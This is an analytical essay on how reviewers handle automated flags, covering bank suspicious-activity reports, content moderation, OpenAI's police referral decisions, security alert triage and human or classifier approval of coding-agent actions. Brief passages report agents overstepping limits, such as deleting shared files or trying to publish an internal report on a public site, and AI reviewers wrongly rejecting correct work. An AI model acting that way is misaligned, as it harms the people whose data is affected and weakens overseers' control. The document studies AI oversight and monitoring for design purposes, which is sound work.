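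In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other US regulators clarified that banks have no duty to do either. If a bank chooses to document a decision not to file a report, "a short, concise statement" will usually be enough, with more detail for complicated cases.

The regulators' main argument was about resources. In FinCEN's announcement, John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said that reports should give investigators the most useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise". The threshold rule provides another argument, because a note narrows the gap between the work of closing an alert and filing a report. If a report costs the bank $100 and a note costs $25, closing the alert saves only $75, and the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything falls from about $8.9 million to $6.7 million.

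The bank still has good reason to keep some record. Without one, a manager can't tell whether a reviewer decided carefully, and the bank loses information about which of its software's rules produce false alarms.

A record also matters for fairness. Takáts assumes that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew when it made the decision, which is partly why the fines in the model depend only on the outcome. A note written at the time would partly solve that problem, because regulators could then judge how the analyst made the decision. A couple of sentences about what the analyst checked would be more useful to them than pages of standard wording.

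Analysts may keep writing long notes because the notes protect them. The guidance did not change the legal requirements or the fines, so an analyst who expects an examiner to ask about a missed case has nearly as much reason as before to document the decision. Money Laundering Watch advises banks to monitor how examiners apply the guidance and to adjust their reporting policies to save effort without becoming less vigilant.

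Nobody seems to have published data on whether banks now write shorter notes or file fewer reports. A fall in filings would be hard to interpret because the same guidance also told banks that a transaction is not suspicious merely because it is near $10,000, the amount above which they must automatically report cash payments. That change could reduce filings even if analysts' notes stayed the same.

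### Deadlines, targets and audits in content moderation

Content moderators usually remove a post if they accept a flag and leave it up if they override the flag. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in 2018, gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts. Companies that systematically failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million, but faced no comparable fine for removing legal posts. A deadline like this makes checking harder, and when a moderator can't find out in time whether a post is a threat or a quotation, the fine makes removal the safer guess.

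Employers' targets for how quickly moderators handle each post also discourage checking, but they encourage whichever decision is quicker, which isn't always removal. If removing a post means choosing the right rule from a long list and leaving it up takes one click, a moderator who is behind schedule will leave more posts up. A strict law could therefore push a moderator to remove a post while a strict time target pushes the same moderator to leave it up.

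Companies also score moderators by having an auditor recheck some of their cases. A moderator then scores best by predicting the auditor's decision. Suppose a moderator is 70% sure a flagged post is harmless but thinks there is a 60% chance the auditor will side with the flag. Removing the post is better for the moderator's score. If auditors check only the posts that moderators left up, wrong removals never affect the score, and the moderator has even less reason to disagree with a flag. An AI company that checked only its reviewers' overrides would create the same incentive.

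The number of legal posts that platforms remove because of such pressure is harder to measure. For a 2024 report, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, had legal experts examine comments deleted from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform. But platforms ban plenty of legal material under their own rules, such as spam and insults, and the people who run a page can delete comments too, so the study doesn't show how many of these comments would have stayed up without legal pressure.

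The platforms' reports under the German law are evidence against the simplest version of the theory. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%, so their staff were overriding most complaints despite the threat of a fine. Many complaints were probably baseless, and because the fine was for systematic failure rather than for each missed post, any single mistake was less frightening.

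US law on child sexual abuse material more closely resembles the banking rules. Platforms must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes them to the police. The law penalises companies that knowingly fail to report and protects those that report in good faith. Police officers interviewed for a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study said they received more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which were urgent. Some reports concerned memes shared as a joke or in outrage, and many lacked basic information about the suspect or the content.

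This looks like Takáts's problem, but both excessive volume and missing detail contributed. A platform could help investigators by filling in the form properly, without reporting less. A missed report can also leave a child with an abuser, so it may be right to accept far more false alarms here than in banking.

The European Union has tried penalising bad flags. Under its Digital Services Act, national regulators accredit expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must handle their notices first. Regulators can suspend or withdraw the status if an organisation's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported. This works somewhat like Takáts's reporting fee, except that only bad reports count against the sender. The law also makes accepting a flag more work for platforms, which must give users reasons for removing their posts and a way to challenge the decision.

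For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed people from seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application, and workloads had grown without extra funding. The interviews suggest that a demanding system can deter small organisations from taking part, regardless of how good their flags are. They don't show whether the threat of losing accreditation makes notices more accurate. Legal scholars worry that platforms will defer to trusted flaggers and remove too much content.

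### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, because it did not see a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

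In February 2026, the same person killed eight people and wounded at least 25 in an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

OpenAI had banned the user for breaking its rules but had overridden the flag as a warning of violence, so it did not refer the user to the police. A ban loses the company one customer, while a referral can send armed police to the home of somebody who was writing a story and expose the company to complaints that it spies on its users. Employees who wanted a referral also had to persuade their managers, while those who opposed it did not have to do anything. If no attack had followed, nobody outside the company would have known about the decision not to refer the user.

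These costs may have influenced the decision, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The decision may simply have followed from a strict rule. Many people describe violence to a chatbot without planning any, and the reviewers did not know what would happen later. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argues that OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether the company followed it. He warns that lower thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could lead to police investigations of innocent people.

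Politicians and victims' families focused on OpenAI's failure to refer a dangerous user. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that victims' families have sued the company. Failing to refer such a user now has much more serious consequences for OpenAI than it did in June 2025.

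OpenAI appears to have loosened its criteria before the killings. About two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the AI minister that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". According to the letter, reviewers could now recommend a referral even if a user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account it had banned in June under the new criteria. The letter gives no exact date for the change, but it must have come after the June decision, and work on it probably began before February.

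If so, OpenAI had looser criteria for some time without applying them to the account it had already banned. A company that changes its criteria can recheck its recent borderline cases, which takes much less work than reviewing every old flag. The letter does not mention such a review.

The statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is also hard to test, because the people making it knew what had happened. People can make flexible criteria fit almost any case once they know the outcome. The statement would be more convincing if reviewers who had never heard of Tumbler Ridge read the same conversations mixed in with ordinary ones and chose to refer them.

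The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT either. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed. Banning was the easy way to act on the flag, and it may have reassured the company more than it should have.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, act against the account or escalate it. Fewer cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

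At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals. Growth in users or in violent conversation may also have increased them.

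The total also doesn't show whether the company is now referring too many people or too few. Suppose 20 of the 200 users would otherwise have attacked somebody. The police would have investigated nine harmless people for each attack they could prevent, and many people would think that worthwhile. If only two users were dangerous, the police would have investigated 99 harmless people for each one, and officers might stop taking OpenAI's referrals seriously. To judge the criteria, outsiders would also need to know how many flagged users the reviewers cleared and whether any of those users later hurt somebody.

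Even OpenAI may find it difficult to count its mistaken referrals. If the police visit a user who was planning an attack and the user gives up the plan, no attack happens, just as none happens after a false alarm. Arrests and charges are an imperfect guide for the same reason. The company would need to know what the police found, such as a weapon or a written plan, and police forces may not be willing to share that.

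A case that OpenAI cites as a useful referral shows the difficulty. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. He left custody on 13 August, so the arrest was probably in June and the referral would not be among the 200.

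The number of referrals alone does not suggest that OpenAI is raising too many false alarms. Two hundred in a quarter is about two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US child protection clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, though an earlier OpenAI report explains that several reports can concern the same user or image. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while someone reviewing a violent conversation has to predict what the user will do. The law also requires OpenAI to report the images, whereas it has made referrals over violence at its own discretion.

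A low number of referrals could also mean that reviewers do not reach many cases in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Loosening the referral criteria does not help with conversations that nobody has read. If the team is still that small, hiring more reviewers might prevent more violence than changing the threshold again, without requiring the company to refer people on weaker evidence.

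OpenAI is also adding a response that needs no reviewer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this keeps happening. Wrongly ending a conversation or pausing an account does far less harm than a mistaken police visit, so the company can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But these measures might also make a referral feel less necessary, as the ban may have done in June 2025, even though ending a conversation doesn't make a dangerous user less dangerous.

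OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular figures. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalation and the number of referrals they make to the police each year. Publishing totals would be an improvement, but totals alone could give companies a new incentive to refer more people. After Tumbler Ridge, a rising number of referrals looks like diligence, and a company can always raise it by referring people who are less likely to be dangerous.

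## What do long queues do to security analysts and to people approving AI agents' actions?

Companies had more automated alarms than their staff could investigate long before they had AI agents to monitor. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Its software raises an alarm, the equivalent of a flag, when activity resembles an attack, and an analyst decides whether the alarm matters. People who approve coding agents' actions do a similar job alongside their own work, and Anthropic has tested how well they do it.

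### Closing or escalating an alarm

A junior analyst usually sees each alarm first and follows a playbook, a written list of steps for that type of alarm. The analyst identifies the device that set it off and its user, looks up the reputation of any outside address, and searches the logs for related activity. If everything looks harmless, the analyst closes the alarm, which counts as overriding it. Otherwise the analyst writes up the evidence and sends it to a senior colleague, or to the customer if the centre works for other companies. Kersten (2023) describes some centres with playbooks so rigid that the junior analyst has almost nothing to decide.

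Accepting an alarm that turns out to be real creates a lot of work. Yang (2024) reports that at NCSA, a US supercomputing centre, investigating a successful attack took 53.2 days on average and usually occupied more than one analyst. A mistaken escalation ends much sooner but still takes up a senior colleague's time.

Closing an alarm isn't always quick either. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university security centre where analysts must file a report to close a ticket. Three of them estimated that an ordinary ticket took 8 to 20 minutes by hand, and much of a shift went on copying details between systems. Closing a ticket is still the easier choice there, but by a smaller margin than clicking "approve" is for someone reviewing an agent's actions.

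### How rare real attacks are

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false, not a measurement. One survey respondent said that one in 100 of the alarms they investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

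Most of these alarms are what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly detects what it was looking for but there is an innocent reason for it. A tool may report an insecure version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Another alarm looks for "drop table", a phrase that can appear in an attack on a database, and it went off whenever one customer sold a type of table with that name. Better detection would not remove many of these alarms, because the software lacks information about the organisation. An AI monitor has the same difficulty when an agent deletes a shared folder because an engineer asked it to.

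Yang, Iyer and Wang provide a rare count of alerts per attack at a security centre. NCSA's systems produced 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, about 79,000 a day, and the centre knew of 11 successful attacks in that time, or about one for every 10 million alerts. This ratio doesn't measure the alerts' precision, because one attack can set off many alerts and the 11 exclude unsuccessful attacks. But analysts at such a centre could go months without seeing an alert that mattered.

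It is less clear how much this affects their decisions. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues for the claim that overload makes analysts' decisions worse. But Alahmadi and colleagues mention an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which staff did not consider false alarms a significant problem. Software vendors publish many surveys on the subject, but *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (Security Boulevard, 2024), which collects their statistics, calls much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless".

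### Pressure to close and pressure to escalate

Some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards them for making the quicker decision. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on responding to security incidents, finds that managers often use inadequate performance measures, which lead to conflict and stress.

Many centres also track average times. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) lists the average time an analyst takes to analyse an alarm and the average time from identifying an incident to handing it over to the people who deal with it. An analyst who closes an alarm after a glance improves the first average and doesn't affect the second. If the analyst instead investigates thoroughly and finds an attack, the first average gets worse and the handover time counts towards the second. Neither average measures how many attacks analysts closed by mistake.

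Analysts who work for outside customers can face the opposite pressure. They told Alahmadi and colleagues that they raise almost anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. One engineer said most analysts are "afraid not to raise" alarms to the customer. The customer's staff then have to deal with the extra alarms, much as investigators do with banks' defensive reports. Two centres could therefore make different decisions about the same kind of alarm because they treat their analysts differently.

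These accounts come from a small number of people, mostly in Britain and recruited through the researchers' contacts. The study didn't compare analysts' decisions under different targets or penalties. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) examines escalation decisions directly, but mainly by simulating analysts, so it can't show how real analysts respond to pressure.

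Escalating an alarm doesn't guarantee anyone will act on it. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card details from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool spotted the attackers' malware. The company's team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business.

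A manager who looks only at workload would not notice this kind of failure. As *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, a system that dismissed every alert would create no work for analysts and miss every attack. When attacks are rare, the share of dismissed alerts that were harmless is not a much better measure. If one alert in 1,000 is real, an analyst who dismisses all of them is right 99.9% of the time.

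### Right decisions with poor explanations

A centre could try to discourage careless closures by asking analysts to explain them, but Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) suggest in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that this is harder than it sounds. They gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases from the centre's records, the usual tools, and half an hour to decide which cases were real and say why.

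The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but fewer than four in ten of their explanations identified the actual cause. In one case, 11 of the 12 analysts correctly recognised a false alarm set off by developers' ordinary activity, but only one could explain it. Some said it simply looked normal. Analysts also complained that information was missing, but it was nearly always in the logs or the centre's list of devices, so they seem to have had trouble finding it in time.

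These results may mean that experienced people can recognise a harmless pattern without being able to describe it, in which case demanding a good explanation makes correct overrides harder. Some of the analysts may instead have been guessing. Four of the six alarms were false, so calling every alarm false would have been right 67% of the time. Either way, a manager who judged closures by their written reasons would reject many correct ones. The time limit of about five minutes per case probably made the explanations worse.

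### When an AI system drafts the report

AI tools can cut the work of investigating an alarm. The university's centre tried one that gathered the evidence, wrote a draft report and recommended what to do. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months. During the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use the tool, and six of them used it on 108 tickets.

They kept at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action and filed a report that recommended none. They never added an action that the tool had not suggested, so every change to the recommendations meant less work for somebody.

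Banstola and colleagues describe good reasons for many of the changes, though they may also partly reflect a bias towards closing alarms. Of the 40 alarms the tool labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those concerned a method of connecting a computer to the internet that looks suspicious in a company but is ordinary among students. On two other tickets, somebody had already taken the recommended action. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the study can't show whether the analysts also closed any real attacks.

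Analysts barely used the tool until its findings became easier to check. At first it reported them as text, and analysts ran only three tickets through it in about four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software attach screenshots of the original search results, which the language model could not have invented. In the last four weeks, analysts ran nearly half of all tickets through the tool. Other improvements came later, so the screenshots don't account for all of the growth. But the analysts signed the reports, so they had good reason to want evidence they could check in seconds.

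The analysts also deleted the tool's expressions of doubt from 26 reports. Anyone who later read one of these reports would see a confident decision, with no sign that the first draft had included doubts.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task.

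The company published these figures to explain why it was handing most approvals to an automated classifier by default. To compare the classifier with people, it hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

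The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier would have blocked most of the commands that testers refused.

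The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

The testers had little to lose by approving a bad command, because the files and the project weren't theirs. Engineers working on their own computers might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command, so the catch rate alone doesn't measure good judgement.

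A permission prompt is also much weaker evidence of danger than a monitor's flag, because fixed rules usually trigger the prompt. A reviewer who knew that one flag in 12 was real, as in the earlier queue, would have far more reason to look closely. So the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of the share of real flags a professional reviewer would catch.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had selected for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with classifier approval. However, users had chosen how to approve actions, and engineers with riskier tasks may have preferred to approve each step themselves. That would raise the manual-approval figure even if they reviewed carefully.

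### Standing permissions

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of the rules were extremely broad. For instance, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do nearly anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

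The 97% approval rate leaves all of this out, because it covers only the prompts that people still saw. The users who found the prompts most annoying had probably stopped seeing many of them. A company that counted only approvals and refusals would miss much of how its staff respond to the prompts.

A standing permission takes a moment to create and saves the user a little effort in every later session. The sandbox Anthropic describes, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage, is safer but takes more work because the user has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

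*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt might show only the command "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever instructions the file contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky it is per session to let an agent act without asking.

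Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an AI agent better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve or reject each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence, such as spending money.

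The group with rules let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with roughly 40% for the group that decided each time. The rules themselves were rarely the cause. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

### Fatigue, rarity or one easy key

Fatigue explains less of the testers' poor performance than the fall in their refusal rate from 17% to 5% suggests. They approved 910 dangerous commands, and would have stopped only about 36 of those if they had refused 17% throughout the session.

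People may already be in the habit of agreeing before they see their first prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people accepted consent requests without much thought when the requests resembled familiar ones. Researchers who start counting at the first prompt can't detect a habit formed years earlier. Yan's results also fit poorly with the simplest account of fatigue, in which people approve more as they see more prompts. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved everything, yet it approved more of the unrequested actions. The two groups differed in other ways, and neither saw enough prompts to get very tired.

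Dangerous commands are rare, which is a better reason to approve quickly. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a command properly, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user would spend 5.6 hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That is worthwhile if such a command would take longer than that to fix. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the user would spend 56 hours. For a personal project with a good backup, it then makes sense not to read every prompt. On a company's shared systems, other people would bear much of the damage, so a user who considers only their own time will read too little.

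People can do much better when problems are common and easy to recognise. Yan's first group stopped about 60% of the unrequested actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. More than a third of the actions the group saw were unrequested, the participants had just practised on examples, and the prompts described actions in everyday language. The two studies used different people and tasks, so we can't tell how much each of these conditions mattered, but the result suggests that people aren't simply bad at reviewing actions.

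In interviews and a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners also said they adjust how closely they check an agent's actions. They consider the action's risk, how well it fits the task and how much they trust the agent, but also how little time they have. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

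The third possibility is that people approve because it is easier. Approving takes one keypress, and the work continues. After a refusal, the user usually has to work out what the agent should do instead. The difference between plans and permission prompts fits this explanation, since a user who rejects a plan was probably going to discuss it anyway and hasn't lost any work yet. But plans are also less frequent and easier to understand, and users often reject them because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

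None of these studies made refusing easier or approving harder while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of the one easy key is unknown. It probably matters most when a user is in real doubt, because a few seconds of extra effort could easily be enough to stop someone from looking up an unfamiliar command.

People also oversee agents by interrupting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions an earlier finding by Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. This works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but it can't stop a single command from deleting a folder.

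### AI reviewers that reject too much

Replacing the person with an AI model removes the boredom and the wish to get home, but the model can still favour one answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check another AI system's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half met them all, and the rest broke exactly one. The models always had the evidence that revealed the error.

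The researchers changed only how much explanation came with each recommendation. Some had none, while others had an account of the checks the recommending system had supposedly carried out. The most detailed account included a claim that the system had verified the same requirement that a faulty recommendation broke.

The models caught at least 99% of errors on average at every level of detail, but such claims made them more suspicious of good work. They wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 60% of those with the most elaborate one. In signal detection terms, the models could tell good work from bad about as well as before, but their cut-off had moved towards rejection.

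Part of the problem was how the evidence was presented. In the basic version, reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and the models cited this in about 60% of their wrong rejections. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and considerably reduced wrong rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. The other two, both Claude models, hardly changed. The worst-performing model stated about the same confidence when it wrongly rejected work as when it correctly accepted it, so a company could not have used its stated confidence to find the mistakes.

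An AI reviewer like this could still be useful for screening flags before a human reviews them. If the average model without any account of the work screened the earlier queue of 1,089 flags, it would forward about 89 real problems and 390 false alarms, raising precision from 8.3% to about 19%. With the most elaborate account, it would forward all 90 real problems but also about 600 false alarms, and precision would be only 13%. These estimates generously assume that the models would make errors at the same rate on flags as on restaurants. The study used only 19 tasks, and the errors in them were much easier to find than a well-hidden problem in an agent's work.

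These models faced no blame or paperwork, so their bias did not come from such pressures. But some AI systems could pick up the effects of those pressures by learning from people who face them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes software that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close and which to escalate. If those analysts closed too many alerts because their managers counted closed tickets, the software would learn to do the same. It would still score well in testing if the developers treated the analysts' decisions as correct.

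## What should happen by default, and which choice should need a justification?

An organisation that reviews flags must decide what happens to a flagged action while it awaits review, what happens if nobody reviews it in time, who may override a flag alone, and what the reviewer must write down. The organisation can make most of these decisions with a single setting, such as "block until a manager approves", but each decision affects reviewers differently.

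The escalation default also determines which choice takes no effort. A reviewer who does nothing overrides the flag if flagged commands run unless somebody objects, and accepts it if they stay blocked unless somebody approves them.

### What happens while a flag waits

In the earlier example, an agent is about to delete a folder on a shared drive. The company can block the command and tell the agent to find another way, or let the command run and review the flag later. It can also choose a reversible pause, either by holding the command until somebody decides or by moving the folder to a recovery area instead of deleting it.

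Holding the command is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the delay. Suppose the flag has an 8.3% chance of being real, as in the earlier queue, and the engineer loses 15 minutes of useful work for every hour of waiting. If the reviewer eventually makes the right decision, the longest wait worth imposing satisfies

0.25 × wait × (1 − p) = p × harm

| What the folder contains | Work lost if the agent wrongly deletes it | Longest wait worth imposing |
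|---|---|---|
| Files with a recent backup | 1 hour | 22 minutes |
| Files that a team could rebuild | 9 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Another team's only copy of its results | 200 hours | 3 days |

The right default therefore depends on facts about the folder that software can often look up before a person sees the flag. When an agent is about to run a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Anthropic now gives its classifier information about whether there are any.

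Moving the folder to a recovery area is better still. The agent can keep working, and if the flag was correct, somebody spends perhaps an hour restoring the folder. The expected loss is about five minutes, however long the queue is. This doesn't work if the engineer needs the disk space immediately, and some actions have no reversible version. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Nobody can reliably take back a published file, so a pause is useful only before publication.

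AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions in roughly this way. It advises companies to let low-risk, reversible actions proceed, notify an operator about medium-risk ones, and require approval for those that are high-risk or irreversible. This is vendor guidance and reports no results, but the calculation above supports using reversibility as a criterion.

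### When nobody decides in time

If the queue is long, the rule for expired flags can matter more than the reviewers do. Suppose the 1,089 flags arrive every week and the reviewers have 150 hours between them. At half an hour per flag, they can check 300. The other 789 expire, and these would typically include 65 real problems and 724 false alarms. All 65 harmful actions go through if the rule is to allow actions whose flags expire, and all 724 harmless ones are stopped if the rule is to block them.

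When a review request times out, AWS recommends sending it to a second reviewer or falling back to a "safe default", because agents can otherwise stall indefinitely. A second reviewer helps when the first is asleep, but not when the whole team is behind. The safe default depends on the action. Refusing to delete a folder is usually safe, but refusing to let an agent restart a failed service prolongs the failure. A company therefore needs a timeout rule for each kind of action. If most flags in a category expire, it needs fewer flags or more reviewers.

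Delays can also build up without anyone choosing them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score reports of possible child neglect. In late 2017 the office that takes these reports was short of staff, and its workers began sorting them by apparent seriousness before running the software. Some reports they had set aside as probably not serious received high risk scores a week or two later. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), managers had no monitoring that would have revealed the delay and were lucky to notice it. They have since tracked the time from each report to its score and to the final decision.

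A timeout can also give reviewers a way to avoid blame. If a difficult flag expires and the action goes ahead, the log may not name a reviewer, whereas the record of an override always does. An unsure reviewer therefore has a reason to let the flag expire. A company can weaken that incentive by assigning each flag to a specific reviewer and recording an expired flag as that reviewer's decision, provided the reviewer had a realistic chance to look at it.

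### Claude Code's fallback

Claude Code combines several of these defaults. A blocked agent first looks for a safer approach, and the user takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The two limits probably detect different problems. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those mistakes were independent, three harmless actions in a row would be blocked about once in 16 million tries. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps attempting something harmful or that something about the task makes the classifier err repeatedly. But a session with 5,000 harmless actions would average 20 mistaken blocks, so a long session could reach the second limit through these alone.

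The user knows the task and can clear up a misunderstanding, but is much weaker protection against an agent that is doing something harmful, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. The fallback hands control to the user in the sessions that the classifier found most suspicious. If the user is away, the fallback presumably pauses the agent, because nobody is there to approve anything, but a user who is present and impatient may just approve the commands. Listing the blocked commands together, with the reason for each, would at least make the prompt look different from the routine ones that people have learned to approve.

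### Who may override a flag alone

Some public services let staff follow a risk score freely but make it harder to override in one direction. Allegheny County's child welfare tool, introduced in August 2016, is the best-documented example. The software predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Staff then decide whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. State law requires an investigation of reports that allege abuse, so the score affects only the others, which mostly concern neglect.

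In the first version, a high enough score made the report a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still override it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes more recent rules. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven. In both cases staff see a label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The county's website still describes the tool as in use but doesn't give its thresholds.

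*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) explains that staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to dismiss a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. The county's 2019 rules also required a written justification for such dismissals, and these overrides were reviewed.

Staff still often overrode the tool despite the extra burden. From December 2016 to November 2018, they investigated 61% of mandatory screen-ins, compared with 47% of reports in the next-highest category. Some of that 14-point gap must be due to the higher risk in the mandatory cases. The county concluded that its defaults had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

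The sign-off may have had little effect because it added little work. Supervisors already had to approve every screening decision, so the main addition was a written reason, and a typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process anyway. Supervisors also had a reason to give, since many of the high-scoring reports concerned older children and allegations that did not look like abuse or neglect to staff. The county replied that hospital data confirmed these children's higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, but it also considered whether services outside the child welfare system would suit them better. A high override rate can mean that neither available choice fits the case. For AI agents, a reversible pause might serve as a third option.

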